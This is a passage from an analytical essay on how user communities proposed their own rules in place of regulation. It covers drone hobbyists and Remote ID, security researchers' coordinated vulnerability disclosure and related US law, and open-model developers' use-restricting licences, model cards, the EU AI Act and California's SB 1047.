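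Clubs' rules now also apply to people who would never join a club, so they reach far more flyers but are harder to enforce. An organization cannot expel a non-member or withdraw their insurance, and it may not know that the person exists. Only the government can penalise these flyers, and it has to find them first. The law now also allows free riding by design, since outsiders can use an organization's code without helping to write it.

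### Remote ID

At the end of 2019, the FAA proposed requiring drones to use Remote ID, a radio signal that broadcasts a drone's identity and position, along with the location of its control station or take-off point. Most drones would also have had to send this information over the internet. After more than 50,000 comments, many from hobbyists, the FAA dropped the internet requirement from the final rule, published in January 2021.

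Flyers can comply with the Remote ID rule by using a drone with Remote ID built in, attaching a separate broadcast module, or flying without the signal inside an area the FAA has approved for this. Recognised community-based organizations and educational institutions can apply for these areas, usually at existing flying fields. The FAA delayed full enforcement by six months, to March 2024, because modules were scarce and many applications for areas were still pending.

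The approved areas give traditional modellers some of what they wanted. Someone with a home-built aeroplane can keep flying it at an approved club field without adding a transmitter. Because the exemption depends on place, a police officer can check where a person is standing more easily than whether the flight falls within an organization's programming. The exemption helps much less if a modeller lives far from a field or belongs to a club that has not won approval.

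Tyler Brennan, a drone flyer who owned the racing shop RaceDayQuads, asked a court to strike down the rule, arguing that making pilots broadcast their location was a warrantless search. The Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit rejected the challenge in July 2022. It reasoned that pilots can rarely expect the location of a drone flown in the open to stay private, and that officials need to be able to find a person who is flying dangerously. The judges left room for later challenges if police misuse the information. Hobbyists shared Brennan's objection, and some worried less about the police than about hostile strangers who could use a phone to find them.

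Remote ID broadcasts a drone's position, but this helps stop the drone only if someone nearby receives the signal and acts on it. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that many local police forces knew little about Remote ID and that the FAA had given them limited help. Even so, Remote ID reaches people outside the clubs, which a safety code cannot do.

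### What radio tracking and two collisions reveal

Radio tracking gives a better picture of ordinary flying than pilots' sightings do, because receivers also record drones that nobody reports. Ryan Wallace and colleagues at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University placed a receiver near Daytona Beach's airport for 13 days in 2018. They detected 192 flights by 73 drones, and about a fifth of the flights went above the height the FAA had mapped for drones there. Not all of these flights were illegal, since recreational flyers near airports only had to give notice at the time. The same group later studied about three years of data from Dallas/Fort Worth and found around two dozen cases in which a drone and a crewed aircraft came within 500 feet of each other, among a far larger number of drone flights.

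Most flyers seem to keep to the height limits, but a sizeable minority do not. Dangerous encounters are rare but do happen. The receivers detected only DJI drones and could not identify which pilots belonged to a club, so the studies cannot show whether members behaved better than other flyers.

The drone pilots in the two best-known collisions were identified. In one, on September 21, 2017, a DJI Phantom 4 hit an Army Black Hawk helicopter east of Staten Island and dented a rotor blade. The helicopter landed safely. Investigators found part of the drone lodged in it and traced the owner through DJI's records. He had been flying for fun from Brooklyn, about two and a half miles away, and did not know about the collision until the NTSB contacted him. The NTSB blamed his decision to fly out of sight and his incomplete knowledge of the rules.

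On January 9, 2025, during the Los Angeles wildfires, a man launched a drone from a car park in Santa Monica to look at the damage. He lost sight of it after it had flown more than a mile, and it hit a firefighting aircraft and tore a hole in the wing. The crew landed safely, but the aircraft was out of service for several days. The drone pilot later pleaded guilty to a federal misdemeanour.

Public accounts do not connect either man with a club, though either may have belonged to one. Each flew in a restricted area and lost sight of the drone, which the Academy's code would not have allowed. Compulsory rules also had gaps. Prosecutors identified the Los Angeles drone as a DJI Mini 3 Pro, which is light enough with its standard battery to be exempt from registration and Remote ID when flown for fun.

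Regulators also cannot count on manufacturers to fill the gaps, because a company that adds a safeguard voluntarily can remove it. In 2015 the Academy praised DJI for building location-based limits into its drones. Days after the Los Angeles collision, DJI announced that it would stop blocking flights in restricted parts of the United States and show pilots warnings instead.

### Safe members, dangerous outsiders

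The Academy's basic complaint was that its members had flown safely for decades and were then restricted because of the behaviour of people who had never joined. The complaint has some merit. Registration was a small burden, but the 400-foot limit took away a kind of flying that many members had done for years. The limit makes most sense where flyers are scattered and unknown to air traffic control. It is harder to justify at a fixed field that local pilots already know to avoid, and the 2024 amendments partly reflect this.

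The claim that members were safe is hard to test. The Academy pointed out that the FAA should not assume an unidentified drone operator was a hobbyist, but the Academy also could not assume that the person was not a member. Of the 340 drones whose type appeared in the Bard researchers' records, 246 had several rotors, like the new consumer drones, but 76 had fixed wings, like most traditional models. Accidents also happened at organised events. In Colorado in 2010, a large radio-controlled model hit a full-size biplane, whose pilot managed to land.

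Perfect flying by Academy members would not have made the whole hobby safe, because most flyers were not members. The Academy claimed about 200,000 members in 2018, and by the end of that year more than 900,000 recreational owners had registered with the FAA. Members could therefore have made up at most about 22 percent of registered flyers, and a smaller share of all flyers, since many people never registered. By 2024 the FAA listed only around 400,000 recreational registrations. Registrations expire after three years, and many owners had probably lost interest or forgotten to renew, so the drop does not show that clubs had come to represent more of the hobby.

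Coverage was probably even lower, because members caused much less than 22 percent of the danger if they were as careful as the Academy believed. Arguing that members were careful therefore weakened the Academy's case that a safety code for members could replace a general rule.

The FAA needed a rule for flyers who weren't members, and to apply it the agency had to tell them apart from members. Section 336 made this very difficult. A drone in the sky looks the same whether or not its owner follows an organization's code, so a regulator that cannot require identification has no practical way to exempt only careful flyers. The Academy's offer to use its own numbers would have identified its members but not the flyers who worried pilots.

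Section 336 was a deflection in this respect. The Academy's code protected people around its fields, but it existed before the law and did not depend on it. The law added a delay of several years in identifying outsiders. The delay has caused no large measured harm, since no drone is known to have caused a fatal collision with a crewed aircraft in the United States. But a few close escapes are a weak basis for estimating the risk of a rare disaster, and nobody knows how many collisions earlier identification would have prevented.

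### A British alternative

Britain can treat club members differently while still taking non-members into account. Article 16 of the EU's 2019 drone regulation, which Britain kept after leaving the EU, allows the aviation regulator to authorise a model aircraft club or association to operate under its own procedures. The association must tell its pilots the conditions of the authorisation and help them become competent. If it learns that a pilot has broken those conditions, it must take appropriate action and, where necessary, inform the regulator.

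The British Civil Aviation Authority has given such authorisations to several national associations. Their members can fly many models above 400 feet in suitable airspace, while non-members must follow the general rules. The regulator can withdraw an association's authorisation if it neglects its duties.

American law requires less of its organizations. To be recognized, they must publish safety guidelines and support clubs and flying sites, but the statute's definition doesn't require them to discipline anyone or report violations. The British arrangement is closer to what Ayres and Braithwaite called enforced self-regulation. It doesn't make nonmembers any safer, but it doesn't stop the regulator from making rules for them.

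### The position in late 2026

American recreational flyers still have the 2018 exception, with its 2024 amendments, and they still have to register and use Remote ID unless their drone is light enough or they are flying in an approved area. The FAA has turned to longer commercial flights. Its Part 108 rule, for drones that fly beyond the pilot's sight, was still a proposal in June 2026. *The Great Drone Debate* (Daleo, 2026) describes the conflict between the rule's promise and fears about safety. If low-altitude commercial traffic grows, hobbyists will share the airspace with operators who have more money and a stronger interest in keeping it orderly.

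The newest restriction is a set of 100 percent import duties on drones, which the White House imposed in August 2026, citing national security, according to *100% Drone Tariff Could Force Users to Buy American* (Daleo, 2026). DJI holds an estimated 70 to 80 percent of the global market for commercial drones, so the duties could change what many Americans fly. A safety code cannot address this restriction, because the government objects to where the drones come from, regardless of how carefully people fly them.

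## Security researchers write disclosure rules, 1998–2022

A security researcher who finds a flaw in a program can make everyone who runs it safer, whereas a model flyer who follows a safety code makes one aircraft safer. The program's maker must first repair the flaw, and users must install the repair, or patch. But criminals can use knowledge of the flaw to break in. In the late 1990s, researchers and software makers argued over who should learn about a flaw and when.

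Supporters of full disclosure published all the details of a flaw immediately on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, sometimes with working attack code. They thought software makers would ignore a flaw until the public knew about it. Their opponents replied that publishing before a patch existed left users defenceless. In 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, called the practice "information anarchy".

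### Laws that could reach researchers

The legal threat came mostly from laws already in force. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization, and a later amendment lets victims sue. Testing someone else's server can break this law even if it does no damage. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 prohibits bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works. Most software is copyrighted, so a researcher could break the law by examining a device at home. Congress made an exception for security testing, but researchers considered it too narrow to rely on.

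In 2001 the recording industry warned Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, that he risked legal action under the DMCA if he presented his team's work on weaknesses in music watermarks. The team withdrew the paper from one conference and presented it at another four months later. In 2008 Boston's transit authority used the CFAA to obtain a court order that stopped three MIT students from giving a talk about flaws in its fare cards. A judge lifted the order ten days later, after the conference had ended. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) traces later federal guidance to threats and lawsuits of this kind.

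### The first written rules

*Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0*, by the pseudonymous researcher rain forest puppy (2000), was an influential early set of rules. It gave a product's maker five working days to answer a report. If the maker did not answer, the researcher should publish. If the maker answered and sent an update at least every five days, the policy encouraged the researcher to wait for a patch. In return the researcher could expect credit, but not money, because a request for payment might look like extortion. This second version incorporated more than 400 suggestions.

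Anyone could adopt rain forest puppy's policy by linking to it in a first email to the maker. No association enforced it, but a maker that stopped replying risked immediate publication of the flaw. The policy was only loosely a counter-proposal, because rain forest puppy was bargaining with makers, not legislators.

Christey and Wysopal (2002), in *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, tried to turn such customs into a standard. Steve Christey worked for MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, and Chris Wysopal for the security company @stake. In 1998 Wysopal and six other members of the hacker group L0pht had warned a Senate committee about weak computer security. Christey and Wysopal submitted their draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, but withdrew it within weeks, as Fisher (2002) reported in *Security Proposal in Jeopardy*.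 Many participants liked the draft but thought the conduct of researchers and companies was outside the task force's role.

### A coordinated disclosure, step by step

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher first reports a flaw to the product's maker, then publishes it after an agreed or fixed time. The 2002 draft set out the steps in detail.

| Step | Researcher | Maker |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Checks that the flaw is real, repeatable and new | |
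| Notification | Sends all known details, including any attack code | Confirms receipt within 7 days and gives a clear response within 10 |
| Validation | Helps the maker reproduce the flaw | Looks for similar flaws and reports progress every 7 days |
| Repair | Allows more time if the maker is acting in good faith | Tries to fix the flaw within 30 days, or explains why it can't |
| Release | Holds back details for up to 30 days, if asked, while users install the patch | Publishes the patch and credits the researcher |

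If the two sides fall out, either can bring in a coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University.

The researcher gives up immediate publicity, a good deal of unpaid time, and the chance to sell the flaw to someone else. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) puts the market value of a new flaw at between $5,000 and $500,000. The maker can no longer ignore the report or fix the flaw in secret. Users take a risk they have not agreed to, because they keep running the faulty program, unwarned, while the researcher and the maker talk.

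Under the draft, researchers were supposed to grant extensions to a maker acting in good faith, so a cooperative but slow company could keep a flaw secret for a long time. Other policies set firmer limits. CERT/CC announced a 45-day deadline in 2000, and Project Zero, a team that Google created in 2014 to find flaws in widely used software, chose 90 days. Under Project Zero's current rule, a report becomes public 30 days after a patch if the patch arrives within the 90 days, and otherwise at the deadline (Google Project Zero, 2019). If the maker issues a patch on day 80, for example, the details come out on day 110. The *90+30 policy* cuts the 90 days to seven when attackers are already using the flaw.

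Project Zero's practice of setting deadlines comes partly from the researchers' own rules, though it is not strictly a user group. Google makes software and competes with several of the companies that receive its deadlines. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Outbound Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* names both Google and rain forest puppy as inspirations and urges all researchers to set time limits.

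### Do makers repair public flaws faster?

The main statistical support for deadlines comes from Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang, who studied flaws recorded by CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus in the early 2000s. They found that while a flaw remained unpatched, disclosure made the software's maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

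A 2016 post on the blog The Shape of Code, *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?*, reanalysed data from this research and found that publicly disclosed flaws had taken longer to repair. The blogger suggested that people tended to report the most serious flaws privately and that makers repaired those first. But after adjusting for severity and other factors, he concluded that private reporting made patches take about 35 percent longer.

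His published results do not support that conclusion. In the kind of model he used, a positive coefficient means a patch arrives sooner, and his average coefficient for private reporting is positive. For a flaw of typical severity, the figures imply that makers patched privately reported flaws faster in 2001 and 2002, and more slowly only in 2003. The model also fitted the data poorly, so it neither overturns nor confirms the original finding.

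Project Zero, which gives makers 90 days to repair a flaw, reported 376 flaws between 2019 and 2021. Makers repaired 351, declined to repair 14 and left 11 unfixed, according to SoS-VO's *Vulnerabilities Found by Google Researchers in 2021 Got Patched*. Only about 5 percent of the flaws passed both the deadline and a 14-day grace period. Schoen (2022) reported for the team that the average repair took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. The deadline was already 90 days when the average was 80, so it cannot explain the whole improvement. Project Zero also has no comparison group of similar flaws without a deadline.

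### Does publication bring attacks?

Several studies have found that disclosing software flaws increases attacks. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used records from 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate traffic, so almost any contact was suspicious. They counted attempts to exploit 328 flaws during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. Attacks jumped and then gradually declined when a maker patched a flaw that had been secret, but fell when the flaw was already public.

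The jump probably occurs because attackers can learn from a patch where the flaw was. Christey and Wysopal had warned makers that anyone with a patch could compare it with the old program and work out what had changed. A maker therefore can't protect users who are slow to install a patch just by saying little about it. However, honeypots record attempts rather than successful break-ins, and they miss attacks aimed at a particular organization.

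Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared flaws that researchers disclosed in full with those disclosed through limited channels. Full disclosure led to earlier attacks on more targets but did not change the total volume of attacks. This supports the researchers who agreed to wait before disclosing flaws in full, since even delaying an attack gives users time to install a patch.

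Publishing attack code seems especially risky. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports on a study by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute of 473 exploited flaws. The study found that publishing attack code before a patch gave criminals a head start without making companies hurry to fix the problem. A researcher can put pressure on a maker by setting a publication date, without releasing a working attack.

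Keeping a flaw secret also leaves people open to attack. Bilge and Dumitras searched records from 11 million computers that ran Symantec's security software and identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. Before disclosure, the attacks went on for an average of 312 days, and 15 of the flaws each affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. Disclosure thus ended a long period in which a few targets had almost no defence, but it exposed many other people to attack until they updated.

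### Users who never patch

The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2004 that disclosing software flaws did more harm than good. According to Arora and colleagues, he argued that finding flaws did not improve software enough to justify the harm, and his earlier work had shown that many users had taken no precautions even weeks after a warning.

A simple model shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that attackers have a probability *p* of finding a secret flaw for themselves, that disclosure makes an attack certain, and that a share *u* of computers is still unpatched when the attack comes. If both kinds of attack do equal damage to an unprotected computer, then

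disclosure reduces expected harm only if *u* < *p*.

If 30 percent of computers remain unpatched, disclosure triples the expected harm when attackers would otherwise have had only a 10 percent chance of finding the flaw, but halves it when they would have had a 60 percent chance.

Nobody knows *p* for a typical flaw. The 18 cases Bilge and Dumitras found show that it is not zero, but the two researchers looked only for flaws that attackers had already found. Automatic updates have probably lowered *u* since Rescorla wrote. The model also leaves out an important benefit of disclosure. Makers that expect outsiders to expose their mistakes have a reason to make fewer of them. Even so, Rescorla was right to count the people who never update, because a patch exposes them to more attacks without protecting them.

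Project Zero has acknowledged part of this problem. A fix often has to pass from the company that wrote a component to the company that built it into a phone, and then to the phone's owner. In July 2025 the team began a trial in which it names the affected product and its maker within about a week of reporting each flaw, though it still withholds the technical details (Willis, 2025). This lets companies further along the chain prepare for the fix, but it doesn't help people whose phone makers have stopped issuing updates.

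### Why this worked better than rider training

Riders' groups that proposed training could not make the riskiest riders take a course, but coordinated disclosure does not need the most dangerous people to cooperate. Criminals never agree to the rules, but a good patch stops them from exploiting the flaw on any computer where it is installed. The number of computers protected therefore depends on how many users install the patch, not on how many researchers or hackers follow the rules.

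Researchers also have some power over makers, which face public embarrassment and angry customers if they miss a 90-day deadline. Riders who ask a state for more training have no similar penalty to apply if the state does a poor job. The researchers' penalty resembles the middle of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, although private citizens or a competitor apply it and no court reviews their decision.

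The result is also much easier to check. Victoria needed a large randomised trial to find out whether coaching riders reduced crashes. Other researchers can often test a patch within days, and anyone can compare the date of a report with the date of the repair. A maker therefore can't easily pass off an empty promise as a repair, though these checks don't prove that total harm has fallen, since attackers may move on to other flaws.

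The researchers' control over one another is much weaker. A researcher who publishes attack code on the first day may lose public credit and some goodwill, but has no licence that could be revoked. The 2002 draft allowed makers to credit people who had ignored the process, because their information could still be useful.

### Legal recognition

The Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from the DMCA's ban on bypassing digital locks, and reviews them every three years. In 2015, at the request of academic researchers and others, the Librarian approved one for good-faith security research on consumer devices, vehicles and some medical devices. Most of it took effect a year later. The 2018 version dropped the limits on the type of device. The exemption covers bypassing a lock but not distributing tools for doing so, and researchers have to seek its renewal at every review.

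The Justice Department extended similar recognition to the CFAA on May 19, 2022. US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research. The definition, which closely follows the copyright exemption, has three parts:

- The person's only reason for gaining access is "good-faith testing, investigation, and/or correction" of a flaw.
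- The person does the work in a way designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public.
- The person uses the resulting information primarily to promote the security or safety of that class of devices, machines or online services, or of the people who use them.

The first part uses good faith to define good faith, so most of the practical guidance comes from the other two parts. Neither the policy nor the exemption requires a researcher to tell the maker first or to wait 90 days. American law recognized the purpose of the researchers' rules but did not make them compulsory, whereas Congress required recreational drone flyers to follow an organization's safety guidelines.

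Critics worry that criminals will call themselves researchers. Under the policy, finding flaws to extort a device's owner is not good faith, whatever the person calls it. Harder cases depend on motive, which prosecutors have to infer from conduct, such as whether someone copied more data than a test needed or demanded money for silence. Payment alone proves little, because many companies now offer rewards for reports. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime specialists before they bring any CFAA charge, which should make decisions more consistent.

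The policy probably changed the law's reputation more than its use. It made official a position that the department had long held informally, according to Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research*. That still matters to a researcher who cannot risk becoming the test case, and CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026) describes the policy as a hard-fought victory after years of advocacy. But it has no effect on civil suits, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*, so a company can still sue a researcher. The policy also does not bind state prosecutors or clearly protect people who test AI systems for problems other than security flaws.

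## Open-model communities propose licences and documentation, 2022–2024

People who publish open AI models could make their case while legislators were still drafting laws, whereas security researchers wrote their disclosure rules after most of the laws that threatened them were in force.

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act dealt mainly with high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. The duties fell on whoever built a model into such a system, so volunteers who posted models online were largely unaffected. The EU's member governments then proposed extending many of those duties to general-purpose AI, including open-source software. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed separate duties for suppliers of foundation models, large models that others can adapt to many tasks. Its proposal exempted other open-source components but not these models.

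Several hundred open models already fitted the Parliament's definition, according to *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a paper that EleutherAI and five other organizations published that July. EleutherAI had been an informal group of volunteers for nearly three years before it became a legal entity. A group like that had no compliance staff and nobody who could promise to keep documents for ten years.

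By then open-model developers had already adopted two safety measures of their own: licences that forbid harmful uses, and standard documentation.

### Licences that restrict use

An ordinary open-source licence lets people use a program for any purpose. A responsible AI licence, or RAIL, gives similar permission but lists forbidden uses. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) recommended such licences "as a complement to governmental legislation", not as a substitute for it. BigScience, a project of more than 1,200 researchers, wrote the first RAIL designed for an open model when it released the language model BLOOM in 2022. Until then, according to an article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, developers who worried about misuse could do little except close access.

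BLOOM's licence belongs to a type called OpenRAIL, which works as follows:

1. The developer publishes the model free of charge, with a list of forbidden uses.
2. Anyone may use, modify or sell it, as long as they avoid those uses.
3. Anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version, must attach the same restrictions. They can otherwise choose their own terms, as Responsible AI Licenses' *From RAIL to Open RAIL* explains.
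4. The restrictions then bind the next recipient in the same way.

BLOOM's licence forbids, among other things, using the model to break the law, spread verifiable falsehoods or predict whether someone will commit a crime. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) compared 77 clauses from seven licences and found that almost all the licences covered discrimination, disinformation and lawbreaking.

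Normally, only the developer who granted a RAIL can enforce it. Someone harmed by a forbidden use is not a party to the licence and usually can't sue under it. Some OpenRAIL licences reserve the developer's right to restrict use remotely, but the developer has no practical way to do this once someone is running a copy offline. The legal scholars Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson have argued that copyright may not protect a model's weights. If they are right, developers would have to rely on contract law, which is harder to use against someone who got the model from a third party and never agreed to the licence.

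A developer also has to discover the violation. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) call the tools for this "severely lacking". Existing scanners can detect that a program contains a particular model, but are much worse at detecting that someone is using it to harass people. When McDuff and colleagues wrote, no court had tested the clauses.

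### How far the licences spread

In September 2022, 1 percent of the licensed models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, had a RAIL. The share reached 10 percent by January 2023 and 24 percent a year later. Much of this growth came from a few popular models, including the image generator Stable Diffusion, because people who published modified versions had to keep the restrictions. The growth is therefore evidence that the inheritance rule had some effect, but not that thousands of developers each chose to restrict their models.

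In the newest count, from May 2025, only 12.1 percent of nearly 650,000 licensed models had use restrictions, while 61.5 percent had ordinary open-source licences. McDuff and colleagues still describe adoption as growing, and the number of restricted models had risen to about 79,000. But the share had halved since the earlier count, unless the two counts classified licences very differently. Another million or so models listed no licence, so fewer than 5 percent of all models on the site had use restrictions.

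Some prominent developers have moved away from use restrictions. The Chinese company DeepSeek put them on its V3 model but released its next major model, R1, under the permissive MIT licence. Many open-source developers had objected to use restrictions from the start, because the freedom to run a program for any purpose is one of the movement's founding principles. The Open Source Initiative's *On the emerging landscape of open AI* cites John Weitzmann of Wikimedia, who argued that such restrictions are ineffective.

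The dangers that developers choose to restrict also differ from those that worry legislators most. McDuff and colleagues ran an online tool that let people assemble their own licences, and users created 308 in 14 months. The most popular clauses prohibited deception, lawbreaking and malware, while the least popular covered activities that risk death or injury. Perhaps users found it hard to imagine how a text generator could cause a death.

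A RAIL can still help a company that wants to follow the rules but would not otherwise know that a model is unsuitable for, say, medical advice. It does little to stop a fraudster, who is already breaking the criminal law. The Academy of Model Aeronautics' safety code likewise had most influence over people who wanted to behave well.

### Model cards and gated downloads

A model card is a document published with a model that describes how the developers built and tested the model, what data they used, and which uses they intend or advise against. Researchers, most of them at Google, proposed the format in 2018, and Hugging Face made it a standard part of a model's page. The card has no means of enforcement, but it can prevent mistakes by people who read it.

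Documentation can also help outsiders trace a fault to its source. EleutherAI and its co-authors give the example of Lensa, an app that turned photographs of women into sexualized pictures. A reporter could search LAION-5B, the public dataset behind the app's image model, and find images that encouraged this. Because the dataset was public, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory were also able to find links in it to more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in December 2023. LAION, the nonprofit that had compiled the dataset, took it offline but could not recall the copies people had downloaded or the models they had already trained.

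Many developers leave the most useful parts of a model card blank. Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face in a study published in 2024. Developers usually described how they had trained a model, but they were least likely to fill in the sections on its limitations, evaluation and environmental impact. Developers have some incentive to do better, since downloads tended to rise when the researchers added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had lacked them.

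A gated download requires the user to log in, share contact details and accept the terms, and the publisher may review each request by hand. This gives the publisher a record of who agreed to what, but it doesn't control copies shared elsewhere. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA language model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly. Meta then had GitHub, the software-sharing site, remove a program that helped people download them. This is one of the few recorded attempts to enforce a model's terms, and it concerned copying rather than harmful use.

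### What the coalition offered the EU

The six organizations behind the July 2023 paper were GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons, EleutherAI, LAION and Open Future. Not all were user groups. GitHub belongs to Microsoft, and Hugging Face is a company that hosts other people's models. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* reports that the company's chief executive had earlier gone to Brussels to argue for exempting developers from the Act.

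Open Future's joint paper *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023) "explicitly does not propose a full-fledged exemption" for open foundation models. The coalition accepted that every foundation model put into service or placed on the market should meet basic requirements for risk assessment, data governance and technical documentation. It also accepted the Parliament's extra duties for generative models, including publishing a summary of copyrighted training material.

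The coalition wanted to confine the remaining duties to models that were offered commercially or exceeded a size or impact threshold. Its biggest objection was to a compulsory quality management system, which requires a defined final product and staff who know the law. Volunteers who trained a model on borrowed computers also could not measure the energy it used, because only the computers' owner had the data. The coalition feared, too, that the Parliament's text would require volunteers to pay outside auditors, although anyone could already inspect an open model.

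These specific objections came from people who had tried to do the work, and the coalition also offered duties it was willing to accept. The riders' groups that opposed helmet laws had offered much less. The final Act became law in 2024 and gave the coalition part of what it wanted.

| The coalition's request | The final Act |
|---|---|
| Define "AI components" | An explanatory recital lists what open-source components include, but the Act has no binding definition |
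| Let people develop components together and post them in public repositories without taking on duties | Suppliers of most open components need no written agreement with makers of high-risk systems, but this exception leaves out general-purpose models |
| Create an AI Office that works with open-source developers | The Act gives an AI Office a central role and sets up an advisory forum |
| Allow limited real-world tests during research | The general research exemption excludes real-world testing, though separate rules permit some tests |
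| Set basic duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for some | All general-purpose models have basic duties, with heavier ones for those that pose "systemic risk" |

Open developers got more relief from documentation requirements than the coalition had requested. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, they need not prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on their models. They must still publish the weights, information about the model's architecture and use, and a summary of the training data, and they must have a copyright policy. The exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk, a category that normally begins at 10²⁵ training operations.

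The documentation exemption assumes that open models are already transparent. Anyone can examine their weights, but test results and known limitations are among the parts of a model card that developers most often leave out. The coalition's own proposal would have been better on this point because it still required documentation from everyone.

Open-source AI systems have a broader exemption than open-source models. The Act applies to them only if they are high-risk, fall under its prohibited practices, or are subject to its transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July 2026 amendments kept this wording. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* warns that the exemptions have limits.

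Volunteers did not learn how the European Commission would apply the rules to them until July 2025, when it published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines treat uploading a general-purpose model to a public repository as placing it on the market, which the coalition had hoped to avoid. The duties fall on whoever developed the model, not on the site that hosts it. Someone who modifies a published model takes on duties only if the modification changes it significantly. As a guide, the Commission suggests a threshold of one third of the computing power used for the original training, and hobbyists who adapt a large model at home use a tiny fraction of that.

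The guidelines also affect RAIL licences. A licence that bans commercial use, or requires extra permission above a certain number of users, does not count as open source under the Act. A developer may still include restrictions aimed at significant risks to public safety, security or fundamental rights if they are proportionate and non-discriminatory. Some OpenRAIL licences may pass this test, but one with a long list of forbidden uses might not. A developer who wants the exemption therefore has a reason to drop the broader restrictions.

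It is hard to know how much the paper influenced the Act. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy pressed for lighter rules on foundation models, based on codes of conduct and model cards, and they had far more power over the result than the six organizations that issued the paper.

### The campaign against SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, targeted much larger developers. The final version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that caused $500 million in damage.

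No volunteer group could afford to train such a model, but many depended on models that companies such as Meta gave away. They feared that Meta would stop if the law held it responsible for what strangers did with modified versions. Developers also pointed out that nobody can shut down a model on someone else's computer.

Wiener amended the bill in response. He limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control and made anyone who spent more than $10 million retraining a covered model responsible for the result. Meta would still have had to consider cheaper modifications, which include nearly everything hobbyists do. The amendments addressed real technical problems, but they were not safety measures, because they narrowed developers' duties without adding a different protection.

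Most of the campaign was plain opposition. Meta, Google, OpenAI, venture capital firms and several well-known AI researchers criticized the bill, and eight members of Congress from California asked the governor to veto it. Hugging Face and EleutherAI signed a letter with the software nonprofit Mozilla about the bill's effects on open-source developers.

In April 2024 the nonprofit Partnership on AI and GitHub held a workshop on open models. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* lists 15 measures and who could take each one. To reduce fake sexual images of real people, for example, developers could screen training data, hosting sites could moderate models made for that purpose, and app makers could let victims report abuse. The list includes responsible AI licences, with the caveat that they may be hard to enforce. The workshop was not part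 of the SB 1047 campaign, and its participants did not have to adopt the measures.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wrote that focusing on the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security", and objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It does not require developers to be able to shut down their models or to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms.

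The campaign against SB 1047 delayed regulation by a year and weakened it. Nobody can say how much harm the original bill would have prevented. The open-model groups probably had less influence on the outcome than the companies and politicians who wanted the same thing. The campaign offered almost no safety measures in exchange, so it was opposition rather than a counter-proposal.

### Regulating uses or models

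As their main alternative, open-model supporters proposed regulating what people do with AI rather than the models themselves. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, made the fullest case for this in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a reply to a white paper that proposed safety standards and possibly government permits for developers of the most advanced models.

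Howard compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, whose makers cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it. He argues that the only way to prevent misuse of a model is to withhold it from the public and offer a restricted service instead. A few companies would then have far more power than everyone else, and other groups would try to steal their models or train their own. He thinks this could be more dangerous than open access, which would let many experts look for threats and defend against them.

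He would instead hold people liable for harmful uses, regulate high-risk applications, and require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. If criminals could use a DNA printer to make a dangerous pathogen, he would secure the printers. This is a real safety proposal, but it assigns most of the work to other people. It suits harms with an identifiable culprit, such as an employer whose hiring software discriminates.

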